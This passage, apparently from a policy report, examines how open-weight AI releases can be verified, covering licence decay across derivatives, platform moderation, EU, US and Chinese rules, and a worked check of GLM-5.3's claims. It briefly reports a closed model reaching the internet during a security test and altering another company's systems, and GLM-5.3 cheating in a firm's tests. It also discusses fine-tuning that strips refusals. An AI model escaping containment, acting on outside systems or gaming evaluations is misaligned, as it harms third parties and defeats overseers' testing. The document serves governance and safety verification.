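A restriction also has to carry over when a model is copied. A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's abilities, but the original's licence terms remain visible only if the next developer repeats them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly these terms disappear. It used data on 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories, collected in October 2025, and found 1,033,781 links between a model and its derivative. It then traced the 133,812 descendants of the 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, for up to ten steps.

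The share of descendants with a visible restriction fell by about two-fifths with each step, halving every 1.31 steps. Xu and colleagues also asked whether public information was enough to determine a model's status. They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence information was missing, or if gaps or conflicts among its ancestors made its status unclear. After one step, 38 per cent of models were decidable. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26 per cent at the sixth and 9 per cent at the seventh.

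Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the share first drops below 20 per cent there. The result for the first step may matter more in practice, because an inspector who picks a direct derivative of a restricted model is already less likely than not to be able to tell from public information which terms apply.

Merging models may weaken licence restrictions a little further. Of the merged models whose parents had a mixture of restrictive and non-restrictive terms, 6.6 per cent came with a permissive licence, compared with 4.5 per cent of those whose parents all had restrictive terms. The age of the models might explain some of this small difference.

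These figures come from one platform at one time, and they leave out repositories with restricted access, whose publishers may take more care over terms. In a test, the software that classified the licences missed about 9 per cent of the restrictive ones. More importantly, the study covers what outsiders can find out, not what the law requires, so a restriction may still bind a developer who never saw it.

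Xu and colleagues argue that the loss is not inevitable in open ecosystems. They studied PyPI, a library of Python software in which packages list the other packages they depend on. They started from packages with a strict licence, scored 1, and followed the dependencies. Average strictness fell to 0.53 after one step, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42 from the third step to the fifth. The comparison is loose because the score measures how strict a licence is overall, not whether it forbids harmful uses.

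### Hosting platforms

After release, hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope come closest to controlling who gets the weights. A publisher can gate a model on Hugging Face, requiring users to log in, share their contact details and accept terms before downloading it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests giving the weights of some future models only to verified users for approved purposes. Such models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

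A verifier can test a gate by trying to download the model without approval. The next step is to search for copies outside the gate, including converted or fine-tuned ones, because a single approved user can defeat the gate by uploading the model elsewhere. Takedowns have the same weakness, since a dead link shows only that one copy is gone.

Moderators also find models harder to judge than pictures or text. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point out that an AI system can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can look at an illegal image and remove it, but can tell little from a model's file about how people will use it, and many harmful uses require the same abilities as legitimate ones.

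The number of altered models also makes moderation harder. The restricted models in Xu and colleagues' study averaged about 70 descendants each, and moderators also have to find the thousands of text models whose safeguards people have deliberately disabled. There seem to be no current public figures on how many models the platforms gate or remove, or how quickly they act on complaints. A verifier can file a test report and time the response, but would need the platform's moderation records to learn how it handles other cases.

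Platforms could at least preserve the licence terms. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no licence information automatically inherits its ancestors' terms. Applying the rule to fewer than half of such models did not move the seven-step horizon, because many family lines contain no usable terms to inherit. A rule that required a declared licence for every affected model, with a restrictive default, worked better, moving the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps at 50 per cent enforcement and 19.8 at 75 per cent, although the second figure varied widely between runs. However, the simulation counts a default label as an answer even though it might not match what the original developer wanted.

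### Whether the substitutes are enough

People who want stronger controls on open weights often point to the platforms and cloud companies. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban on dangerous models would affect criminals as well as law-abiding users. Criminals would still need to get the weights from a platform or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. Bans on other harmful things reduce harm even though some people go on using them.

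*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access on its own moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy instantly, rather than to the centrifuges that governments track to control nuclear material. The paper recommends placing controls in the hardware and making commercial distributors bear a proportionate share of liability for foreseeable harm. Because governments could misuse controls in chips for censorship, it also recommends approval by several countries, public logs and expiry dates.

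Both arguments are stronger for some models than for others. Loading even the smallest download of Amazon's Ergo would almost fill the memory of eight 80-gigabyte processors. Most people who want to run it will have to rent machines, so a cloud company's identity checks and bans could still stop some of them. The larger gpt-oss model runs on one such processor, which a small group can own and use without any company knowing. Compression and distillation also keep transferring abilities from models that need rented machines to models that don't.

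The substitutes also work better on some users than on others. A hospital or software company has a reputation to protect and lawyers to advise it, so it will probably install the recommended filter, read the licence and apply a patch. A casual abuser may give up if the altered model is no longer on the main platforms. A capable attacker with a private copy can ignore all these controls, and a developer can limit what that attacker does only through measures taken before release, including the choice not to publish.

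## Who can demand records that the weights do not contain

A developer's files and employees are the sources for what it removed from its training data, what its own testers found and why it decided to publish the weights. Most people have no right to demand documents or testimony from the company, so verification depends on those who do.

| Who may ask | Whom | For what | Are open-weight models covered? |
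|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, access to the model, corrective measures | Yes, with fewer duties below the systemic-risk level |
| The US government, in a voluntary review | Developers that take part | Access to new models for a safety review | Reportedly not, at least for US companies |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Six US companies | Evidence about internal controls | Unclear, though Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published weights |
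| California | Developers of the largest models | Published safety policies, incident reports | Yes, if the training run was big enough |
| Chinese regulators | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Explanations of training data and algorithms | If the developer also runs such a service |

### What the EU requires of developers

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act also covers companies based outside the EU. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video.

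Providers that release a model as open source are exempt from three of their duties under the Act. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

| Duty | Most models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
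| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's architecture and information on usage as well as the weights, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence that forbids commercial use would presumably fail. Meta's Llama licence might also fail, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

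The exemption frees developers from keeping some of the records a verifier most needs. These records, the technical documentation, cover the training process, the data, the computing power and the energy used. A verifier can learn almost none of this from the downloaded weights. An exempt developer still has to publish a summary of its training content, but the AI Office may find few documents to check it against.

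Whether a developer qualifies for the exemption also depends on the amount of computation used in training, which outsiders can't calculate without knowing the number of training tokens. A developer that understated this number could claim the exemption and would then keep no documentation that might expose the error. If the reported number is accurate, outsiders can easily check whether the model exceeds the threshold. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. Because Meta released the model before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

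A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

### The code of practice

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

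Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the chapter must send the AI Office a report. The company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, explain how it decided to proceed, and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This report could establish whether the company saw a dangerous result and released the model anyway.

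The company must also arrange for independent outsiders to evaluate the model. These evaluators should get suitable access to the model's internals, the version with the fewest safeguards, and relevant training data and earlier results. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has reason to consider acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must have no reason to expect materially more risk. A closed model would be a doubtful reference for an open release, because the code lists release strategy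 and the removal of guardrails among the sources of risk.

After release, the company must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights can satisfy the first requirement. If the model poses a systemic risk, the second could also cover private copies that the company has trained not to refuse, like those OpenAI made of gpt-oss. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

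The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to distribute the model. Refusal training that an attacker can easily remove should therefore count for little in an open release. The code suggests filtering training data and withholding the weights at first, among other measures. It sets no figure for sufficient robustness, so two companies could get the same score on the same tampering evaluation and reach opposite conclusions about whether their safeguards are sufficient.

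Some of the code's other measures stop working once a company publishes a model's weights. For example, the code lists recalling a model as a remedy for unacceptable risk, but a company can't recall published weights. The duty to protect the weights from theft also ends then. This duty doesn't apply to any model less capable than at least one open-weight model, so a strong open release can end it for other companies' weaker closed models.

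The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply, but an outsider can't hold them to the code's more specific promises.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. They then have to document only their changes and new training data. If nobody knows the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for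 others.

These limits spare ordinary developers a lot of paperwork, but they also exempt almost everyone who removes safeguards. The longest fine-tuning attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used 305 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion. That is less than 0.06 per cent of the original training, or about 1/600 of the one-third limit. Anyone who wants records of such a modification will usually depend on the modifier's goodwill or the hosting platform.

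### The AI Office's powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

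*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission conducts inspections. The Commission can ask for weights, source code and access to the machines that host the model, at any level of access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the inspectors' work. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

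Inspectors of an open-weight model already have the weights and can test them privately, so they gain more from seeing the source code and documents and from asking what happened to versions the developer never published.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act on preliminary evidence of a breach and keep a model off the market while it investigates. This could stop a planned release but couldn't recall a published model.

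The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. Mätzler describes these requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* from the viewpoint of a lawyer whose firm represents providers. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on a model and for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can be particularly useful to a verifier because they may know about documents that a company left out of its reply.

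The EU AI Office's limited staff may matter more than its limited powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, which suggests that it will ask for cooperation before imposing fines.

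The AI Office may also have nobody in the EU to question, because a foreign developer of an exempt open-source model does not need a representative there. The office could still send a request abroad, but a company with no European staff, customers or assets would have less reason to answer.

### The United States

The US government runs a voluntary safety review of new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reported that open-weight models from US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Some commentators read the exemption as covering Chinese models too. Outsiders can't establish whether they are right, or what the government asks of participating companies, without the framework's text.

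The government can still test open-weight models despite the exemption. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without needing a review programme. But the government loses the chance to test an exempt model and ask for internal results while the developer can still hold back the weights.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before they settle the standards for the audits.

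An auditor inside one of these companies could examine why the company published a particular model. The audit's value depends on whether it covers open-weight releases, which files the auditor sees and who reads the findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Neither Amazon, which released Ergo, nor any Chinese developer is a party to the accord.

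California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and any role outsiders played in it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The act also protects certain whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

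SB 53 has no open-source exemption, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. But its training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's. A mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters would reach it only after about 333 trillion training tokens, or through very extensive later training. The act also doesn't require an independent audit. It bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the public can compare their statements with test results, but it gives outside testers no right to see the underlying files. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, so anyone relying on SB 53 should check its current status.

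Lawsuits are another way to obtain records. When book authors sued Meta over Llama's training data, the court process brought out internal messages about downloading pirated books. No extraction test could have revealed those messages. However, lawsuits are slow and produce only records relevant to the case.

### China

Chinese regulators can demand training records under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. A company under inspection must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and its algorithms, and provide technical help. The measures exclude organisations that develop models without offering a service to the public in China, so a company that only published weights would seem to fall outside them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also run chatbots, so regulators can question them about models that people download worldwide, but a foreign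 verifier has no right to see the answers.

A national cybersecurity standards committee issued the first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 as guidance, without penalties. The framework warned that security flaws in a foundation model can pass to models built on it, a particular concern when thousands of developers build on the same open-source release. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Such guidance can shape later rules and standards, but it doesn't by itself compel a developer to hand over records. A regulator can enforce the framework's recommendations for open-source models only if a binding rule contains the same requirements.

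### The dispute over exempting open models

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a company should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes a model's weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which the exemption for open-weight models would excuse from review. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the US market for every model, open or closed, American or foreign.

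One objection to equal review is that reviewing safeguards has little value if anyone can remove them. Reviewers can address this by stripping the safeguards themselves and testing what remains. The case for equal review therefore assumes that reviewers get the weights before the public does and have the time and skill to tamper with them. MacCarthy instead replies that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. This reply is weak because the owner of a closed model can reject a harmful fine-tuning job or close the account.

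MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail, which assumes that platforms can recognise altered copies. On a platform with millions of models, even a lineage test that is rarely wrong would produce many false alarms, so people would have to check its results.

Supporters of an exemption can argue that publishing the weights already gives reviewers more than most closed developers do, because anyone can test the model, repeat the result and publish it. They also fear that Chinese models would replace American ones. An article in Just Security argues that many universities, start-ups and governments will build on open models whatever the US does, so shutting down American releases would push them towards Chinese ones. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

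This position assumes that testing after publication is soon enough. That may well be true for a biased or unreliable model, because users can switch to a corrected version. It is a poor assumption for a model that helps people make biological weapons, because testers would discover the danger when it was too late to withhold the weights.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a different kind of safe harbour, which would keep independent risk evaluation and give companies a reason to accept it. Leading companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed the evaluation.

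Companies usually want their models to pass safety tests, but it might also lead a company that wanted the legal protection without giving away its model to prefer failing. Evaluators would have to watch for exaggerated danger as well as hidden danger, and the schedule would pressure them to decide quickly.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order took effect because one company controlled all access. Khawam argues that for open weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

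A government could act before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. After publication, it could order hosting platforms and cloud companies to check their customers, or control the sale of chips. Each option depends on somebody being able to verify a user's identity, nationality or purpose. An article in Just Security argues that requiring such checks for open models would destroy the open access that defines them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that don't work and focusing on the companies that provide access to models.

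A US licensing system for weights might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any such system to include free-speech protections. US courts have generally required systems that license speech to have clear criteria, prompt decisions and a route to judicial review. With those protections, a licensing agency would need enough evidence before publication to defend its decision in court. The government's voluntary review could supply some of that evidence, but American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from it.

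## A worked check of one release: GLM-5.3

Someone without these legal powers can still check much about a release. GLM-5.3 is a useful example because Z.ai made specific claims about it, withheld the weights on safety grounds and then published them. The verifier has to establish what Z.ai released and when, list the claims, run whatever checks are possible, and report only what the evidence supports.

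### The release and its dates

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, a tiered programme gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

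The public could use the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article written while the weights were still pending, lists subscriptions and an API already on sale. Tse and colleagues give the order of release as the partners' evaluation, then wider access and the API, then the weights, but they don't date the first two steps. A verifier therefore can't tell how long the partners had the model before paying customers did.

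Sources disagree on the publication date. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives 28 August, and IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported on the 29th that Z.ai had announced the download the evening before. Hugging Face's record shows that Z.ai created the *GLM-5.3* repository on 25 August, which at least partly explains the difference, because a developer can create a repository privately and make it public later. A careful verifier would write that Z.ai created the repository on 25 August and announced the weights on 28 August.

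The same record gives 4 September as the date of the last change, so someone who downloaded the model on the first day may have slightly different files from someone who downloaded it a week later. Anyone with the earlier files can check the repository's history to see what changed.

### The licence

GLM-5.3's licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, with one added condition, which noze describes in detail. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it sells access to the model as a service, for inference or fine-tuning, and its revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. Businesses are exempt if they build the model into a product for end users or only relay requests to a model hosted by somebody else.

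The clause covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect. A small host needs no review, even if it has no filter or monitoring. The clause therefore does little to improve safety at the hosts most likely to be careless, though it gives Z.ai some say over the biggest ones.

The condition may also disqualify GLM-5.3 from the EU's exemption for open-source models, in which case Z.ai would have to keep technical documentation that the AI Office could request. Training with more than 10²⁵ operations would also disqualify it. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so its training would reach that figure after about 42 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 40 billion)). Z.ai's model card doesn't give the number of training tokens.

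### Ten claims and how to check them

The next step is to separate the claims, because an announcement can mix things anyone can test with things only the company knows. Some of the ten claims below come from Z.ai, and others come from reports about the release.

| Claim | Class | Check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The download is Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Weights | Compare file hashes with those in Z.ai's repository | Anyone |
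| GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 | Weights and records | Run a lineage test on the two models | Anyone who can store both; only Z.ai has the training records |
| It scores 84.5% on CyberGym | Weights | Repeat the benchmark under the same conditions | A laboratory with large servers |
| It more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests | Weights | Run both models with equal budgets | A laboratory with large servers |
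| Z.ai trained it to reject malicious tasks | Weights and records | Count refusals before and after tampering | Any well-equipped laboratory; only Z.ai has the training data |
| Z.ai screens requests and monitors the model's work | Deployment | Send suspicious requests to Z.ai's service | Customers, and an auditor with access to the logs |
| Security partners evaluated the model first | Records | Ask the partners what they tested, and when | The partners, or a regulator |
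| The model found 2,436 software flaws | Records | Match each disclosed flaw with its fix | Software maintainers; anyone, once a flaw is public |
| Only selected partners get the restricted tier | Ended by release | Try to download the weights without approval | Anyone |
| The largest hosts must pass a security review | Records | Read the licence, then ask a host for its result | Anyone can read the licence; Z.ai and the host know the result |

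### Which files, and which parent

The repository holds 141 weight files totaling about 756 gigabytes, with 753 billion parameters, nearly all stored at 8 bits. The files are in the safetensors format and come with no Python code, so they are relatively safe to load. There is no signature file, so the evidence that the model came from Z.ai is the account name. The chat template adds instructions for using tools and a line that sets the reasoning effort, which is "max" by default. It contains no safety instruction.

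A finding should name the exact revision, which begins aca966e, because several other models have similar names. Z.ai published a 16-bit copy of GLM-5.3 on the same day. GLM-5.3-Flash is a separate model with 321 billion parameters and an ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze, so somebody who says they tested "GLM-5.3" at home probably means Flash. There are also compressed copies, such as Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF*. Cornelißen puts the minimum size at 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, and test results from the 8-bit files may not hold for a copy that small.

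In its *GLM-5.3* model card, Z.ai says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training (the training after the main run). The repositories for the two models have the same architecture label, which is consistent with the claim, but an unrelated model of the same design could also have that label. A lineage test on the two sets of weights would be much stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have published one.

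A positive result would still leave part of the claim unverified. The weights would be closely related whether Z.ai trained both models from a common base or continued from the finished GLM-5.2, as the DeepLearning.AI article describes. They would also be related if Z.ai had done additional general pretraining, which would contradict the statement about post-training. Only the training records can establish whether it did.

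### The benchmark scores

In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Z.ai's card gives GLM-5.3 84.5 per cent, Anthropic's Fable 5 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6. The lead over Fable 5 amounts to about 11 of the 1,507 tasks, and GLM-5.3's score comes from a single run. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.845 × 0.155 ÷ 1,507) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

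The three models may therefore be equally good. A task-by-task comparison could separate them better, since they faced the same tasks, but the card gives only totals. EvoLink, a company that sells access to AI models, says that Z.ai's Chinese documentation gives GLM-5.3's score as 83.5 per cent, which would put it third. A verifier should ask Z.ai which figure is right before repeating that the model came first.

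Test conditions can change a score by far more than a point or two. *CyberFactory* (2026) ran GLM-5.2 on CyberGym with a limit of one hour per task and got 43.3 per cent. Z.ai set no time limit and reported 77.2 per cent on its card. Differences in the software around the model may also explain some of the gap. A score of 50 per cent for GLM-5.3 with a one-hour limit would therefore not refute Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3.

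A fair repeat would use the settings in the card's footnotes: version 2.1.207 of Anthropic's Claude Code software to run the model, maximum reasoning effort, a temperature of 1.0, no web tools and no time limit. Z.ai also removed the tested software's Git history, which could reveal how developers later fixed a flaw, and restricted network access to prevent cheating. The tester should also read a sample of transcripts, because the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 cheating to get correct answers in the firm's own tests.

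Running all 1,507 tasks is expensive. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) cut the workload by 86.7 per cent, to roughly 200 representative tasks. On four models, including GLM-5.3, the success rate changed by less than one percentage point. The smaller set makes a preliminary check affordable for more laboratories, but it can't confirm a lead of 0.7 percentage points.

On the ExploitGym exploitation tests, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours and 130 within six, compared with 29 and 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai adjusted each model's time for how fast it generates text, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so these are not clock hours.

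noze takes this to mean that every model got the same number of tokens. The footnote seems to fit the opposite reading better, with each model's tokens converted into time at its own speed. Two hours would then allow GLM-5.3 about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 288,000, before allowing for time spent on other work. If so, part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 (105 tasks to 36) could come from the larger allowance. Z.ai could resolve this by publishing the token counts.

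A result for one open-weight model is also weak evidence about another. The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that the alarm over such models may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 never executed arbitrary code on ExploitBench's 41 tasks when the US and UK institutes tested it. But Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scores 54.4 on that benchmark and Kimi K3 scores 32.2, so the article's reassurance may not apply to GLM-5.3.

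Outsiders have confirmed more about the model's general ability. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 60 points on its index, the same score as Kimi K3. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the model ranked second on FrontierSWE, an independently run test of difficult software projects.

### Safeguards and partner testing

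*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring are part of Z.ai's service. The model's repository contains no filter or guard model, so anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only whatever refusals are in the weights. The model card gives no refusal rate or other safety result.

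Measuring the refusals is hard because Z.ai promotes the model for defensive security work, and finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. A tester could write pairs of requests that are identical except that one mentions the owner's permission and the other a plan to steal data. If the model refuses only the second, the training has had some effect. That training would do little against an attacker who doesn't mention the plan, and testers would still need a tampering evaluation to establish how easily someone could remove the refusals.

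Z.ai said it would use the two-week delay partly to strengthen the model's safety controls, yet the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores on the card are the ones it announced on 14 August. Z.ai may have changed only the service around the model, or it may have changed the weights. If it changed the weights, either the scores stayed the same or the card gives the earlier version's scores. A hash of the version that the partners tested would have shown whether the weights changed, and answers that customers saved from the API in August could still help.

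*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names the organisations that worked with Z.ai on testing, including Tsinghua University, Nankai University, Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. A verifier can ask each of them what it tested. The main reported result is that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. This is evidence of what the model can do, but it has almost no bearing on whether its safeguards work or whether publishing it was wise.

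The count varies between reports. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai classed 1,097 of the flaws as medium-to-high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical and high, and credits Z.ai's GLM models in general. SemiAnalysis also reports an average age of 26.6 years. This seems high for a list that includes flaws in Android, which came out in 2008, so the average may cover only some of the flaws. Z.ai has a public disclosure site, and a maintainer who has fixed one of the flaws can confirm it. Confirming 50 flaws this way would be good evidence for those 50, but not for the total.

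### Writing the finding

Suppose a laboratory sends GLM-5.3 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. A model that complied with 1 per cent of such requests would refuse all 300 in only about one test in twenty, so the laboratory can report with 95 per cent confidence that the model complies less than about 1 per cent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives nearly the same limit. If the model had complied with two of the 300, the limit would rise to about 2.1 per cent.

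This limit is valid only if the trials are independent. If the laboratory wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the model might respond the same way to all ten versions. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5 per cent.

A finding based on this hypothetical result might read:

Revision aca966e of GLM-5.3, run at 8-bit precision with Z.ai's chat template and maximum reasoning effort, refused all 300 requests for help with breaking into computer systems. This result implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that it complies with fewer than about 1 per cent of similar requests under these settings. The test did not cover other subjects, other settings or modified copies.

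Shortening the finding to "GLM-5.3 refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests" would leave out every condition it depends on. An afternoon of fine-tuning might produce a copy that refuses nothing, and the original finding would still be correct.

The verb in a finding should also show who has checked the claim. "Z.ai reports" suits a figure that only Z.ai has produced, however plausible it looks. "Confirmed" should mean that an independent party repeated the check on the same files and got a compatible result. If nobody has run a check, the finding should say so and leave the result blank. The published evidence supports only cautious statements about the ten claims.

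| Claim | Evidence published since | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| File identity | File list and revision, but no signature | Z.ai's Hugging Face account distributes these files as GLM-5.3. |
| Shared base | Both sets of weights, but apparently no lineage test | Z.ai says the models share a base, and their architecture labels match. |
| CyberGym score | Full test conditions, and outside runs under different ones | Z.ai reports 84.5% from one run with no time limit; a lead over Fable 5 is not established. |
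| Exploitation gains | An outside report that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks | The model can produce working attacks; the size of the gain over GLM-5.2 is Z.ai's figure. |
| Refusal training | A model card with no refusal rate | Z.ai says it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. |
| Screening and monitoring | A download with no filter | Z.ai says its own service has these protections; the published files do not include them. |
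| Partner evaluation | Partners' names | Z.ai says named partners tested the model before release; their findings on its safeguards are not established. |
| Software flaws | Z.ai's disclosure site | Z.ai reports 2,436 flaws, and outsiders can confirm those with public fixes. |
| Restricted tier | A download that needs no approval | The restriction no longer limits who can obtain the model. |
| Review of large hosts | The licence text | The licence requires a review; whether any host has passed one is not established. |

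### What changed when the weights came out

Before Z.ai published the weights, customers could send prompts to GLM-5.3 and the partners could test it under conditions Z.ai set. Afterwards, anyone with the hardware could compare the weights with GLM-5.2's, repeat the benchmarks on a fixed copy, examine the model's activations and find out how much work it takes to remove the refusals. CAISI and Anthropic published their own assessments within about a month. Publishing the weights did not make it easier to check the claims about the partners' evaluation and the extra fortnight of testing, because Z.ai and its partners have not published the evidence for them.

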